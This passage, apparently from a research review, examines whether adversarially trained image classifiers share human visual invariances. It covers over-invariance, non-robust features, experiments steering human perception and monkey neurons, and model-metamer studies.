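| Starting point | A photograph of the class | Random noise |
| Search | Away from the photograph, keeping confidence high | Towards the class, until confidence is high |
| Confidence required | At most 0.2 below that of the photograph | Above 0.9 on CIFAR-10, 0.8 on ImageNet |
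| Meaning of "extent" | Average confidence over blends of pictures | Number of directions in which samples vary |
| Result for robust networks | Larger for ResNet-50, no clear increase for DeiT-S | Fewer dimensions |

A robust network's confidence changes slowly as a picture changes. A photograph of a goose can therefore be altered a great deal before the network stops classifying it as a goose, and noise must also be altered a great deal before the network starts classifying it as one. These two results are compatible because the region of pictures assigned to a class can extend far around that class's photographs and still be far from noise and from photographs of other classes.

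The required confidence level also affects which images a region includes. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks assign only 60% to 70% confidence to the CIFAR-10 test photographs they classify correctly. A 90% threshold therefore excludes typical cat photographs from a robust network's "cat" region, but not from that of an ordinary network, which often has at least 95% confidence.

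For the ResNet-50 triangles, the comparison depends heavily on the required confidence. At roughly 0.7, the region covers 54% of the ordinary network's triangles and 85% of the robust network's. At roughly 0.9, it covers 51% and 49%. These levels are approximate because Balasubramanian and colleagues set them relative to each source picture. The robust ResNet-50's extra invariance thus consists mainly of blends that it classifies with moderate confidence, which a fixed requirement of 0.9 would exclude. For DeiT-S, the robust network's region is smaller at every comparable level. At roughly 0.75, for example, it covers 20% of the triangles, compared with 67% for the ordinary network.

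Salvatore and colleagues checked whether the starting point mattered by repeating the search for the truck class from photographs of other objects instead of noise. The distances were only slightly shorter, which supports their result about distance. It does not show how far the region extends around photographs of trucks, which Level Set Traversal addresses.

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), reported a trend in the opposite direction. The team took random flat slices through image space, each passing through a photograph of some other class, and searched each slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% confidence. In three-dimensional space, a line usually meets a plane because their dimensions add up to three, but two lines usually miss each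 other. By the same reasoning, if a slice of a D-dimensional image space needs d* dimensions to hit a region reliably, the region has about D − d* dimensions. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, this estimate was above 3,000, in an image space of 3,072 dimensions.

In that study, networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and other common corruptions. However, Fort and colleagues did not use adversarially trained networks, and a network that is robust in their sense can still fail against a carefully chosen perturbation. Their measure also depends on how wide the region appears from the starting photograph, so, like the later measure, it does not separate the region's shape from its distance.

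### Photographs as a substitute for human concepts

The claim of exponential misalignment also needs a corresponding dimension for people, and Salvatore and colleagues used the dimension of photographs in the dataset. They report a participation ratio of about 10 for a CIFAR-10 class, whereas Fort and colleagues had reported 260. If 260 were right, the most robust networks, at about 250, would already have about the same dimension as the photographs.

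The lower figure is more credible. Fort and colleagues also found that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in a class, which limits the participation ratio to about 121 (98 divided by 0.9²). Their figure of 260 therefore cannot come from the formula given above.

A more basic problem is that the photographs in a dataset are only a small part of what people would call a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings, in strange colours and under heavy noise. The CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark assumes that people give the same label to a photograph and to every picture within 8/255 of it. If that is true of even one cat photograph, the region people call "cat" extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio of the photographs does not reflect this, because it describes only how they differ from one another.

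A fair comparison would put people through the same procedure as the networks, starting from noise and changing the image only until they saw a cat. The resulting images would probably show cats partly obscured by noise. They would keep much of the noise's variation, so their participation ratio could be far above 10. The gap between people and networks might still be large, but its size is unknown.

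The sampled pictures are stronger evidence of a mismatch than the dimension counts are. Ordinary networks confidently label pictures that look like noise to people, and robust networks do the same for most classes. But this error, like the one with Borji's noise pictures, is different from keeping the same label when the object changes.

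## Why have researchers thought that robust features are human features?

Many researchers have concluded that adversarial training gives a network features that people also use, although even the most robust networks confidently label some pictures that look like noise to people. The researchers have good reasons, because attacks on robust networks, unlike those on ordinary ones, often change what people see. This is strong evidence about the changes a robust network responds to, but over-invariance concerns the changes it ignores.

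### Ignoring what people ignore

Tsipras and colleagues argued from invariance that adversarial training should bring a network closer to human vision. If a network's loss stays low under every perturbation in the threat model, its features can hardly be responding to those perturbations. People don't respond to them either, because researchers choose perturbations too small to matter to people.

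They used a toy task to explain what an ordinary network relies on instead. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1. The first number in the input equals y 95% of the time. The other d numbers are random, with variance 1 and a mean of ηy, where η is small. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, each of these numbers alone barely helps predict the label, but their average has the same sign as y more than 99% of the time.

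An ordinary classifier relies on the average. An attacker can reverse that average by shifting every number by 0.06, which drops the classifier's accuracy below 1%. The same attack barely affects the first number, so adversarial training makes the classifier rely on it instead. Its accuracy is then 95%, with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do well on both counts in this task. If accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most

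δ × p / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the first number, here 0.95. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. They suggested that something similar may explain why networks outscore people on some benchmarks, since networks can use faint clues that people naturally ignore. If so, the accuracy that a network loses in adversarial training is partly the cost of giving up clues that people never used.

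### Gradients that trace the object

The first evidence was visual. The gradient that PGD follows has one number for each value in the input image, and the size of that number shows how much the value matters to the loss. Tsipras and colleagues displayed these numbers as pictures, which looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other parts of the object for adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They only rescaled the numbers and clipped extreme values, whereas researchers had previously needed elaborate methods to get anything recognisable from an ordinary network.

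Large attacks on robust networks had made CIFAR-10 pictures look like members of another class, and they did the same to larger photographs. Tsipras and colleagues trained a network at an l2 radius of 1 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes, and attacked it with changes of size 40. When they blended each original photograph with its attacked version in different proportions, the results formed a smooth, plausible series from one class to the other, much like those that image generators produce.

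The results are more impressive because nobody had trained these networks to generate images. But Tsipras and colleagues described the gradient experiments as exploratory and relied on their own impressions of the pictures.

### Two new datasets from one

Ilyas and colleagues asked whether the features themselves could be separated. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average is still positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for every picture:

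average of ( min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

To make a dataset that contained mainly robust features, they started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and did the following for each training picture x with label y:

1. Pick another training picture at random, whatever its label.
2. Alter it by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to those of x.
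3. Store the result under the label y.

The randomly chosen picture is unrelated to y, so any of its features that remain after the procedure are useless for predicting the label. Only the features that the robust network extracts from x should be useful. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

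| Training data | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered test pictures | Accuracy under l2 attacks of size 0.25 | Accuracy under l2 attacks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original pictures | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Made with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Made with the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

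A network trained on the new pictures was fairly robust without any adversarial training, so the fragility of ordinary networks depends partly on the data. The pictures made with the robust network resembled the originals whose labels they carried, while those made with the ordinary network looked more like the randomly chosen pictures. A network trained on this second set still got 87.7% of the ordinary test pictures right.

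In a second experiment, they removed the visible connection between picture and label. They perturbed each training picture by at most 0.5 in l2, so that an ordinary network misclassified it as another class, and then labeled it as that class. In one version, the new class was always the next on the list, so every label was wrong to people. A faintly perturbed bird was labeled "cat", and a cat was labeled "deer".

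Networks trained on these pictures still correctly classified 43.7% of unaltered test pictures from CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 64.4% of those from Restricted ImageNet. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class at random, the figures were 63.3% and 87.9%. The networks had learned to recognise real cats from pictures of birds with faint cat-related patterns, so these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, even though people don't see them.

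### Why the distinction refers to people

Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples a human phenomenon. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a tail or a pair of ears has no special status. A feature is non-robust only relative to a set of allowed perturbations, which people choose according to what looks similar to them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss non-robust features because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture.

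From here it is a short step to the idea that removing non-robust features leaves human ones. The definition does not support that step, because a robust feature only has to predict the label and survive the attack. A mathematical example in the same paper shows what adversarial training adds. Ilyas and colleagues modelled two classes as clouds of points, with spread Σ and opposite means. For an attacker limited in l2, they showed that the classifier behaves as if the spread were

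Σr = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and 1/λ grows with the attacker's limit. Suppose the spread (variance) is 0.01 in one direction and 1 in another, and the class means are equally far apart in both. An ordinary classifier gives the first direction 100 times as much weight, because it is so consistent. If 1/λ is 0.1, the two spreads become about 0.14 and 1.19, and the first direction gets only about nine times as much weight.

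The classifier now measures distance in a way that is closer to the l2 norm. Human perception affects this measure only through the choice of norm, and under the l2 norm, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can be no larger a change than adding harmless noise. Ilyas and colleagues themselves concluded that making a network both robust and interpretable would require building human priors explicitly into its training.

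### A reply: some adversarial examples are just bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) most seriously challenged a simple reading of it. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that contain no useful features of the target class. His attack changed a picture so that one CIFAR-10 network mislabeled it while ten similar networks still labeled it correctly. With perturbations within 8/255, the attack fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard PGD examples fooled a new network 52.1% of the time.

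Nakkiran then repeated the experiment that shifts every label to the next class. A new network trained on standard PGD examples classified 23.7% of unaltered test images correctly. A network trained on his examples classified only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label. It had learned the wrong labels from the visible objects, as a person would have, because the perturbations contained nothing it could learn instead.

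Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the obvious feature is extremely robust. The task was to tell nearly all-black pictures from nearly all-white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value. But when he trained a large network until it fitted even the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to alter its answer. He considered the definition of non-robust features vacuous, since every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all real data.

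In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing bugs can't remove the problem entirely. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this. They matter more for the claim about human features, because a network can become more robust by losing bugs like these without replacing inhuman features with human ones.

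Other replies questioned how much of the accuracy came from invisible patterns. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh found that when the new labels were random, faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. The version with fixed label shifts guards against this because its robust features point to the wrong class. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures that all had wrong labels, and it still learned to classify the ordinary test pictures. He treated the original result as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this supported their point, because such errors can teach a new network only if they reflect features that work on real pictures.

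Later work cast doubt on both the usefulness of non-robust features and the robustness gained from robust ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They called these features shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also trained such networks on pictures containing only robust features, and AutoAttack still fooled most of the networks. Training on robust features therefore does not guarantee a robust network, let alone one that sees as people do.

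### Changing what people see

The best behavioural evidence comes from a large experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, where earlier evidence had been impressions of a few pictures. They altered photographs using four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained at l2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal categories.

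In the main comparisons, the changes had an l2 size of up to 30. Random changes of that size do not affect people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Changes designed with the ordinary network also had almost no effect on people, but those designed with the network trained at radius 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. At size 30, these changes were ten times the training radius, so the network could still be used to design changes that affected people well outside its training ball.

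People could also be steered towards a chosen category. At size 30, they picked the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Moving the photograph towards a real picture of the target category, within the same limit, had no effect. Steering worked almost as well on photographs from the internet and social media (55%). When the starting image was pure noise, people picked the target 70% of the time, although for some categories the resulting pictures were often unconvincing. People had to choose one of the nine categories, so picking the target doesn't prove that they saw a clear animal.

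More robust networks did not always produce picture changes that influenced people more. Changes designed with the network trained at radius 1 were much less effective than those from the network trained at 3, but training at 10 made the changes somewhat less effective for their size. Gaziv and colleagues also tested the altered pictures on a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start. People typically needed a change about twice as large as this network did for their answers to shift as much. Along these directions, the robust network is still more sensitive than people, which is the opposite of over-invariance.

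### Steering neurons

Other researchers tested the brain more directly. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Nobody can compute a gradient through a living brain, so they built a stand-in from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and fitted it to recordings from 21 sites. Each day they designed perturbations with the stand-in, showed the pictures to the monkey and used the responses to improve the stand-in. After six days they measured each site's sensitivity:

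sensitivity = average of ( largest change in response within distance ε ) / σ

where σ is how much the site's response normally varies between pictures. They computed the same quantity for units in artificial networks.

The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, and slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the neurons and the adversarially trained units could be larger, because the imperfect stand-in may have missed the changes that affect the neurons most. An l2 change of size 1, which is less than turning one pixel from black to white, measurably altered the neurons' responses.

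When Guo and colleagues altered pictures from a neural site's least preferred category by a change of size 10, the site fired at 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from its most preferred category. The altered pictures usually did not look like the preferred category, so a change can strongly affect a neuron without altering what people see.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) also used model-guided changes to steer activity at chosen sites in the same part of the macaque brain. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites an experiment by Prince and colleagues (2026) in which adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary networks did. Together these studies suggest that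 the agreement is more than wishful interpretation of a few pictures.

The measurements compare each unit's or neuron's largest response to a small change, and the change that produces that response can differ between them. A unit and a neuron could therefore have equal scores and respond to entirely different things, so the robust units' lower sensitivity does not show that they are over-invariant.

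People's visual systems represent the frames of a natural video along a straighter path than the raw pixels do. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured this in networks as the average angle between one frame-to-frame change and the next, where a smaller angle means a straighter path. Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and most were straighter than the pixels. Networks built to resist blur, noise and similar corruptions did not show this effect. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also gave the correct label a steadier probability from frame to frame. But steadiness alone is weak evidence of human-like vision, because a network that ignored real changes in the scene would also be steady.

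### From visible changes to ignored ones

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues described the representations of robust networks as "seemingly closer to our human intuitions". They added that much research relied on this idea, although nobody had confirmed it. Their review also discusses overly-robust features, which withstand attacks so well that they no longer track what people see. This contradicts the idea that robustness makes features more human, because the most robust features should then be the most human.

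The contradiction disappears because robustness is necessary for a feature to match human vision, but not sufficient. People ignore tiny changes to an image, so any feature that matches their vision must be robust to those changes. But many other features are robust to them too, such as the number of bright pixels in a handwritten digit. The invariance argument of Tsipras and colleagues has the same gap, since a classifier that gives every picture the same label ignores everything that people ignore without using any human features.

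The steering experiments seem to fill this gap because they test how networks respond, not just what they ignore. They support the claim that changes a robust network responds to are usually visible and meaningful to people. Ruling out over-invariance would require evidence for the converse claim, that the network responds to every change that alters what people see. A simple example shows that the first claim can be true when the converse is false.

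Suppose people tell birds from fish by two cues, wings (a) and beak (b). Both cues are 1 in a typical photograph of a bird and −1 in a typical photograph of a fish. People answer "bird" when a + b is above 0. A network uses only the wings and answers "bird" when a is above 0. Both classify every typical photograph correctly. Starting from a typical bird, three changes have these effects:

| Change to the picture | Network's answer | People's answer |
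|---|---|---|
| Lower the wing cue by 1.5 | Fish | Bird |
| Lower the wing cue by 2.5 | Fish | Fish |
| Lower the beak cue by 2.5 | Bird | Fish |

An attack on the network follows its gradient, which involves only the wings, so the gradient would highlight a part of the animal that people recognise. A large attack would change people's answers as well as the network's, although people would need a change twice as large, roughly as Gaziv and colleagues found. The network would look quite human by all these tests. But the attack would never produce the third change, which is where the network is over-invariant, because altering the beak doesn't affect the network's score.

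The example shows that the steering results would look much the same if robust networks ignored half of what people use, though it does not show that real ones do. In the main experiments, Gaziv and colleagues used a network to choose image changes from a space of 150,528 dimensions, so they tested people only on directions that the network already responded to. They did not claim to have found every small change that alters what people see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* likewise points out that a partial match between two systems is enough for effects on one to carry over to the other.

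This matters for tools that use robust networks as a substitute for human judgment. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, used one to define a distance between pictures. They wanted to find small, meaningful changes that would alter another classifier's answer. For a tiny change v, the squared length is

Σk wk ‖Jk v‖²

where Jk v is the resulting change in layer k of the robust network and wk is a weight that corrects for the layer's size. On three image datasets, their method produced better results than methods based on pixel distance or on the features of ordinary networks. That is what one would expect if robust features filter out meaningless noise. But if none of the chosen layers responds to v, its length is zero, however obvious the change is to people. Any over-invariance in the network becomes a blind spot in the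 distance.

To find such blind spots, researchers need changes that people notice, or pairs of pictures that the network treats as the same, so that they can compare the network's answers with people's. The redrawn MNIST digits allowed this comparison, and a person chose what to change using a pixel editor, without relying on a network's gradient.

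## Can people recognise images that a robust network treats as equivalent?

Model metamers can reveal changes that a robust network ignores, unlike steering experiments, which change a picture in directions the network responds to. A model metamer is a synthetic picture that produces nearly the same activations in one layer of a network as a natural photograph does. If people can't tell what the metamer shows, that layer does not preserve the information people use to recognise the object.

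Adversarial training makes a network's metamers much easier for people to recognise, although people still fail to recognise many of them. This seems to conflict with the digit experiments, in which robust networks were more over-invariant than an undefended one.

### Making a metamer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers as follows:

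1. Show the network a photograph, such as one of a bear, and record the activations A in a chosen layer.
2. Start a new picture as faint random noise around mid-grey, and record its activations A′ in the same layer.
3. Compute the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖ and its gradient with respect to the new picture.
4. Change the picture slightly to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights as they are.
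5. Repeat from step 2 with the changed picture, for 24,000 steps in all.

Starting from noise avoids favouring any particular object. The match is never exact, so the researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of pictures, and the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

These networks pass information in one direction, from layer to layer, so two pictures that match in one layer also match in every later layer. Metamers made from an early layer usually look almost the same as the photograph, because the network has discarded little information by then, while those made from a late layer can look completely different.

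### What recognition can and cannot test

The word "metamer" comes from the study of human perception, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths are metamers if people see them as the same colour. Feather and colleagues used a less strict test for their pictures, asking only whether people put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. They did so because a network trained only to name objects may reasonably ignore details that people would notice at once, such as a bear's position.

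If people fail to recognise the images, the network's invariances differ from theirs on this task. Success alone proves little, because a network that copied its input from layer to layer would produce perfect metamers without recognising anything.

Since a network can lose its oversensitivity and still be over-invariant, Feather and colleagues did not know in advance whether adversarial training would help.

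### From noise to partly recognisable pictures

The experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified about 89% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

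For ten networks without adversarial training, people's recognition of the metamers fell from layer to layer and was close to chance by the last layer. Many metamers from the late layers looked like noise. Results were similar for four networks trained without labels and for two trained on pictures with altered textures to make the networks rely more on shape.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) had already given some reason to expect better results from robust networks. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues searched for pictures whose representation in a robust network matched that of a given photograph. The pictures they found resembled the photograph, even when the match was at a late layer. Tramèr and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that it is hard to find two pictures that people label differently but that have nearly the same logits in a robust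 network. However, Engstrom and colleagues judged the pictures by eye.

Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise metamers from three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and two of AlexNet, an older and simpler design. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of ordinary networks. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. For one adversarially trained AlexNet, people recognised final-layer metamers about as well as metamers from a much earlier layer of the version trained on random perturbations. They recognised that version's final-layer metamers no better than chance.

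The robust networks' metamers also looked smoother, which could have explained why people recognised them more easily. To check this, the researchers generated metamers from an ordinary AlexNet, adding a term to the search that rewarded smooth images. This made the metamers easier to recognise, but by less than adversarial training did.

In every case, people recognised late-layer metamers less often than natural photographs, and many metamers were still unrecognisable. The problem may be worse than this task shows, because a rough outline can be enough to pick the right icon out of 16. Results were similar for networks trained to recognise spoken words. Adversarial training generally made their metamers easier to understand, but not as clear as natural speech.

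### Greater robustness, but not always better metamers

Across 26 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have more recognisable metamers (a rank correlation of 0.73). Most of this correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two modified versions of AlexNet show more directly that robustness alone does not determine how recognisable a network's metamers (images it treats as equivalent to an original) are. One version blurs its internal signals slightly before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. They were about equally robust to attacks, but the version with blurring had much more recognisable metamers, mainly when these were generated from its middle layers. Something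 about adversarial training other than the robustness it produces therefore seems to help make metamers recognisable.

Feather and colleagues tested whether other networks could recognise each network's metamers. Metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 were usually as unrecognisable to other networks as they were to people. Other networks recognised metamers from robust networks more often. Across 219 layers from many networks, average recognition by other networks correlated strongly with recognition by people.

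The researchers concluded that much of the mismatch comes from invariances specific to a single network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these rather than replace them with new ones, since other networks were better at recognising the metamers of adversarially trained networks.

People might also have individual peculiarities, which would make the mismatch less informative. Nobody can test this by computing a metamer for a person's visual system. Feather and colleagues replied that changes in training and design greatly reduce the peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system need not have them. But the improvement in networks does not show that people lack such peculiarities.

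Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, searched for human metamers more directly. They altered photographs along directions defined by texture statistics in a robust ResNet-50, and adjusted the size of each change according to whether a participant could tell the result from the original. Participants were less sensitive to changes in early-layer statistics than in late-layer ones. Kamao and colleagues inferred that the network matches people less well in its early layers.

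That doesn't contradict the earlier finding that people easily recognise metamers made from early layers, because the two experiments test for opposite faults. When people miss an early-layer change that the network registers, the network is oversensitive. Metamers reveal changes that a layer hardly registers.

### How the search decides the verdict

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, tried to explain why some researchers had found human-like invariances in the late layers of ordinary networks while others had found none. They traced the disagreement mainly to the loss that each group used to generate its pictures. In general form, it is

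‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

where x_t is the photograph, x is the new picture and g gives the activations in the chosen layer. The first part is the mismatch that Feather and colleagues used. R is an optional extra term, and λ sets its weight. Some researchers had used an R that favours smooth, natural-looking pictures. Nanda and colleagues added a version that favours pictures as unlike the photograph as possible, measured by LPIPS, the distance based on another network's activations.

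Each network's score was the share of images that were closer in LPIPS distance to the photograph than to the noise the search started from.

| Network | No extra term | Favouring natural-looking pictures | Favouring pictures unlike the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
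| CIFAR-10 VGG16, adversarially trained | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |

The extra term, R, matters because many pictures can produce the same activations. The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 values, while the picture has about 150,000. Each search returns only one matching picture, and R influences which one. Even an ordinary network can seem somewhat human-like if R favours natural pictures, and a robust network can look almost as bad as an ordinary one if R favours dissimilar pictures.

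Nanda and colleagues recommended the search with no extra term for comparing networks, because nearly every network scores close to zero under the hostile search. That is sensible for a ranking, but the hostile search is more relevant to over-invariance, just as an attack reveals more about robustness than random noise does. A network can have many recognisable metamers and still treat a very different picture as equivalent.

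The near-zero scores may exaggerate how different some of the pictures look to people, because the search increased LPIPS distance and LPIPS then scored the result. People rated only the pictures made without an extra term. In the printed examples, however, the search did produce pictures that look nothing like the photograph, even for a robust network. An extra term can also make the activations match less closely, as Feather and colleagues found when they rewarded smoothness.

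People gave robust networks much higher scores than LPIPS did. For the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, they judged 99.5% of the pictures closer to the photograph than to the noise, compared with 5% for the ordinary version. They also matched 97% of the robust network's pictures to the right one of three similar photographs, where guessing would give 33%. People did far better on these tasks than on the naming task because they could see the original photograph, which can make a smeared picture of a bear easy to match even if it is hard to name after a brief glimpse.

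The network's design also mattered. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained VGG16 and ResNet-18 had similar robust accuracy (48% and 51%), but people judged 96% of the ResNet-18's pictures closer to the photograph and only 39% of the VGG16's. This is further evidence that resisting attacks does not guarantee human-like invariances. Some of the best LPIPS scores came from a ResNet-18 trained without labels to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture, including adversarial ones.

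### Matching several networks at once

If metamers are unrecognisable because of one network's peculiarities, matching several networks at once should make them easier to recognise, because the image can then differ from the original only in ways to which all the networks are invariant. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of three or four networks, switching networks every ten steps of a 40,000-step search. It matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

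Other networks were good at recognising late-layer metamers from groups of convolutional networks, whether or not the group was adversarially trained. Convolutional networks combine features from neighbouring parts of a picture, whereas transformers can relate distant parts directly. Ordinary transformers produced metamers that looked unnatural and were not well recognised. Robust transformers produced natural-looking metamers that closely resembled the original photographs, but other networks often misclassified them.

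Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with about 25 other networks and no human participants, so their result doesn't show that people can't recognise the metamers. They relied on the close relation Feather and colleagues had found between recognition by networks and by people, but that relation is an average across many layers and can fail in a particular case. Lukas and colleagues noted that small changes can make a network misclassify a picture that people still identify easily. Poor recognition of the robust transformers' metamers may therefore reflect oversensitivity in the networks that judged them more than over-invariance in the transformers.

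### Stretching a picture while holding one score

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images further from the original photograph. A metamer has to match the original across a whole layer, but their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, holds only one output steady, such as the score for "cup", while making the image differ as much as possible from the original at an earlier stage. That stage can be the pixels, a middle layer or a deep layer.

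The method doesn't need gradients. An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the algorithm tries 50 lists at a time. It ranks the pictures by how well they meet the two goals, putting first those that no other picture beats on both, and uses the best 30% to guide the next round. The search runs for up to 500 rounds.

Tausani and colleagues applied the method to an ordinary ResNet-50 and to one adversarially trained at an l2 radius of 3. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. The researchers then showed the images to 25 people for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among 12 categories.

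People recognised the robust network's pictures more often overall, but their accuracy on those pictures was highest after stretching the pixels and fell as the stretching moved to deeper layers. For the ordinary network, stretching the deep layer gave the most recognisable pictures, so the robust network's advantage shrank with depth. People classified pictures generated purely to maximise a category's score in the robust network about as well as natural photographs, so simpler tests like this would have missed the effect of depth.

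Pictures from an l-infinity version of the robust ResNet-50 instead stayed recognisable, or became more so, as the stretching moved deeper. But they were tested only on other l-infinity-trained networks, so it is unclear whether people would recognise them too.

The method has limits as a test of over-invariance. Even if the "cup" score holds steady, another category's score could overtake it and change the network's label. The generator was also trained on natural pictures and steers the search towards them. In Nanda and colleagues' terms, the search combines a bias towards natural-looking pictures with a push away from the original. The bias may be why the ordinary network's pictures did not all look like noise.

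### Representations and decisions

Tramèr and colleagues knew that the inversion results of Engstrom and colleagues seemed to contradict their digit experiments. They replied that Engstrom and colleagues had studied internal representations, whereas the digit experiments tested final classifications after changes of limited size. Robustness under a norm that doesn't match human perception can force a network to misclassify images, but it implies nothing about the network's earlier layers.

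The logic is sound. Suppose g is the part of the network that computes the representation and h is the part that turns it into a label:

f(x) = h(g(x))

A network must give the same label to two pictures with the same representation, but it can also give the same label to pictures with different representations. Suppose a network represents a digit by two numbers, the brightness of a stroke that makes it a 3 and the brightness of a stroke that would make it a 5. An unaltered 3 is (1, 0). Someone redraws it, changing each number by at most 0.3, and the result is (0.7, 0.3), which we'll suppose people read as a 5. If the network labels a picture 3 whenever the first number is larger, it still labels this one 3, so its decision is over-invariant. Yet the two representations differ, so the pictures are not metamers, and a metamer test of this representation would not detect the problem.

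Tramèr and colleagues describe the inversion result in terms of logits, which determine the label directly, so the distinction is finer than the reply suggests, but it still holds. Matching the logits means matching every score, while keeping a label only requires the same score to stay highest. Redrawing a digit can raise the score for 5 considerably and still leave the score for 3 highest.

The stretching experiment gives the reply some support. Metamers keep the representation in a deep layer fixed, and people recognise robust networks' metamers fairly well. Stretching changes that representation and keeps only one class score fixed, and the l2-robust network's pictures become harder to recognise. Some of the invariance that people don't share may therefore arise in the network's last steps, where many different representations lead to the same score.

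Other differences between the experiments could matter as much. The digit networks were trained within balls large enough to contain other digits. The ImageNet networks were trained at an l2 radius of about 3, a tenth the size of the changes that altered most people's answers in the steering experiments. The cause of over-invariance inside the ball was therefore probably much weaker in the ImageNet networks. Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Feather and colleagues ran both tests on the same networks, so it is unclear how much of the conflict comes from the distinction between representations and decisions.

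### Unrecognisable or a different object

The two sets of experiments also differ in which human responses count as failures. A metamer that looks like noise fails the naming task. Invariance adversarial examples include a redrawn 3 that people confidently read as a 5, but not noise-like metamers or Borji's noise pictures.

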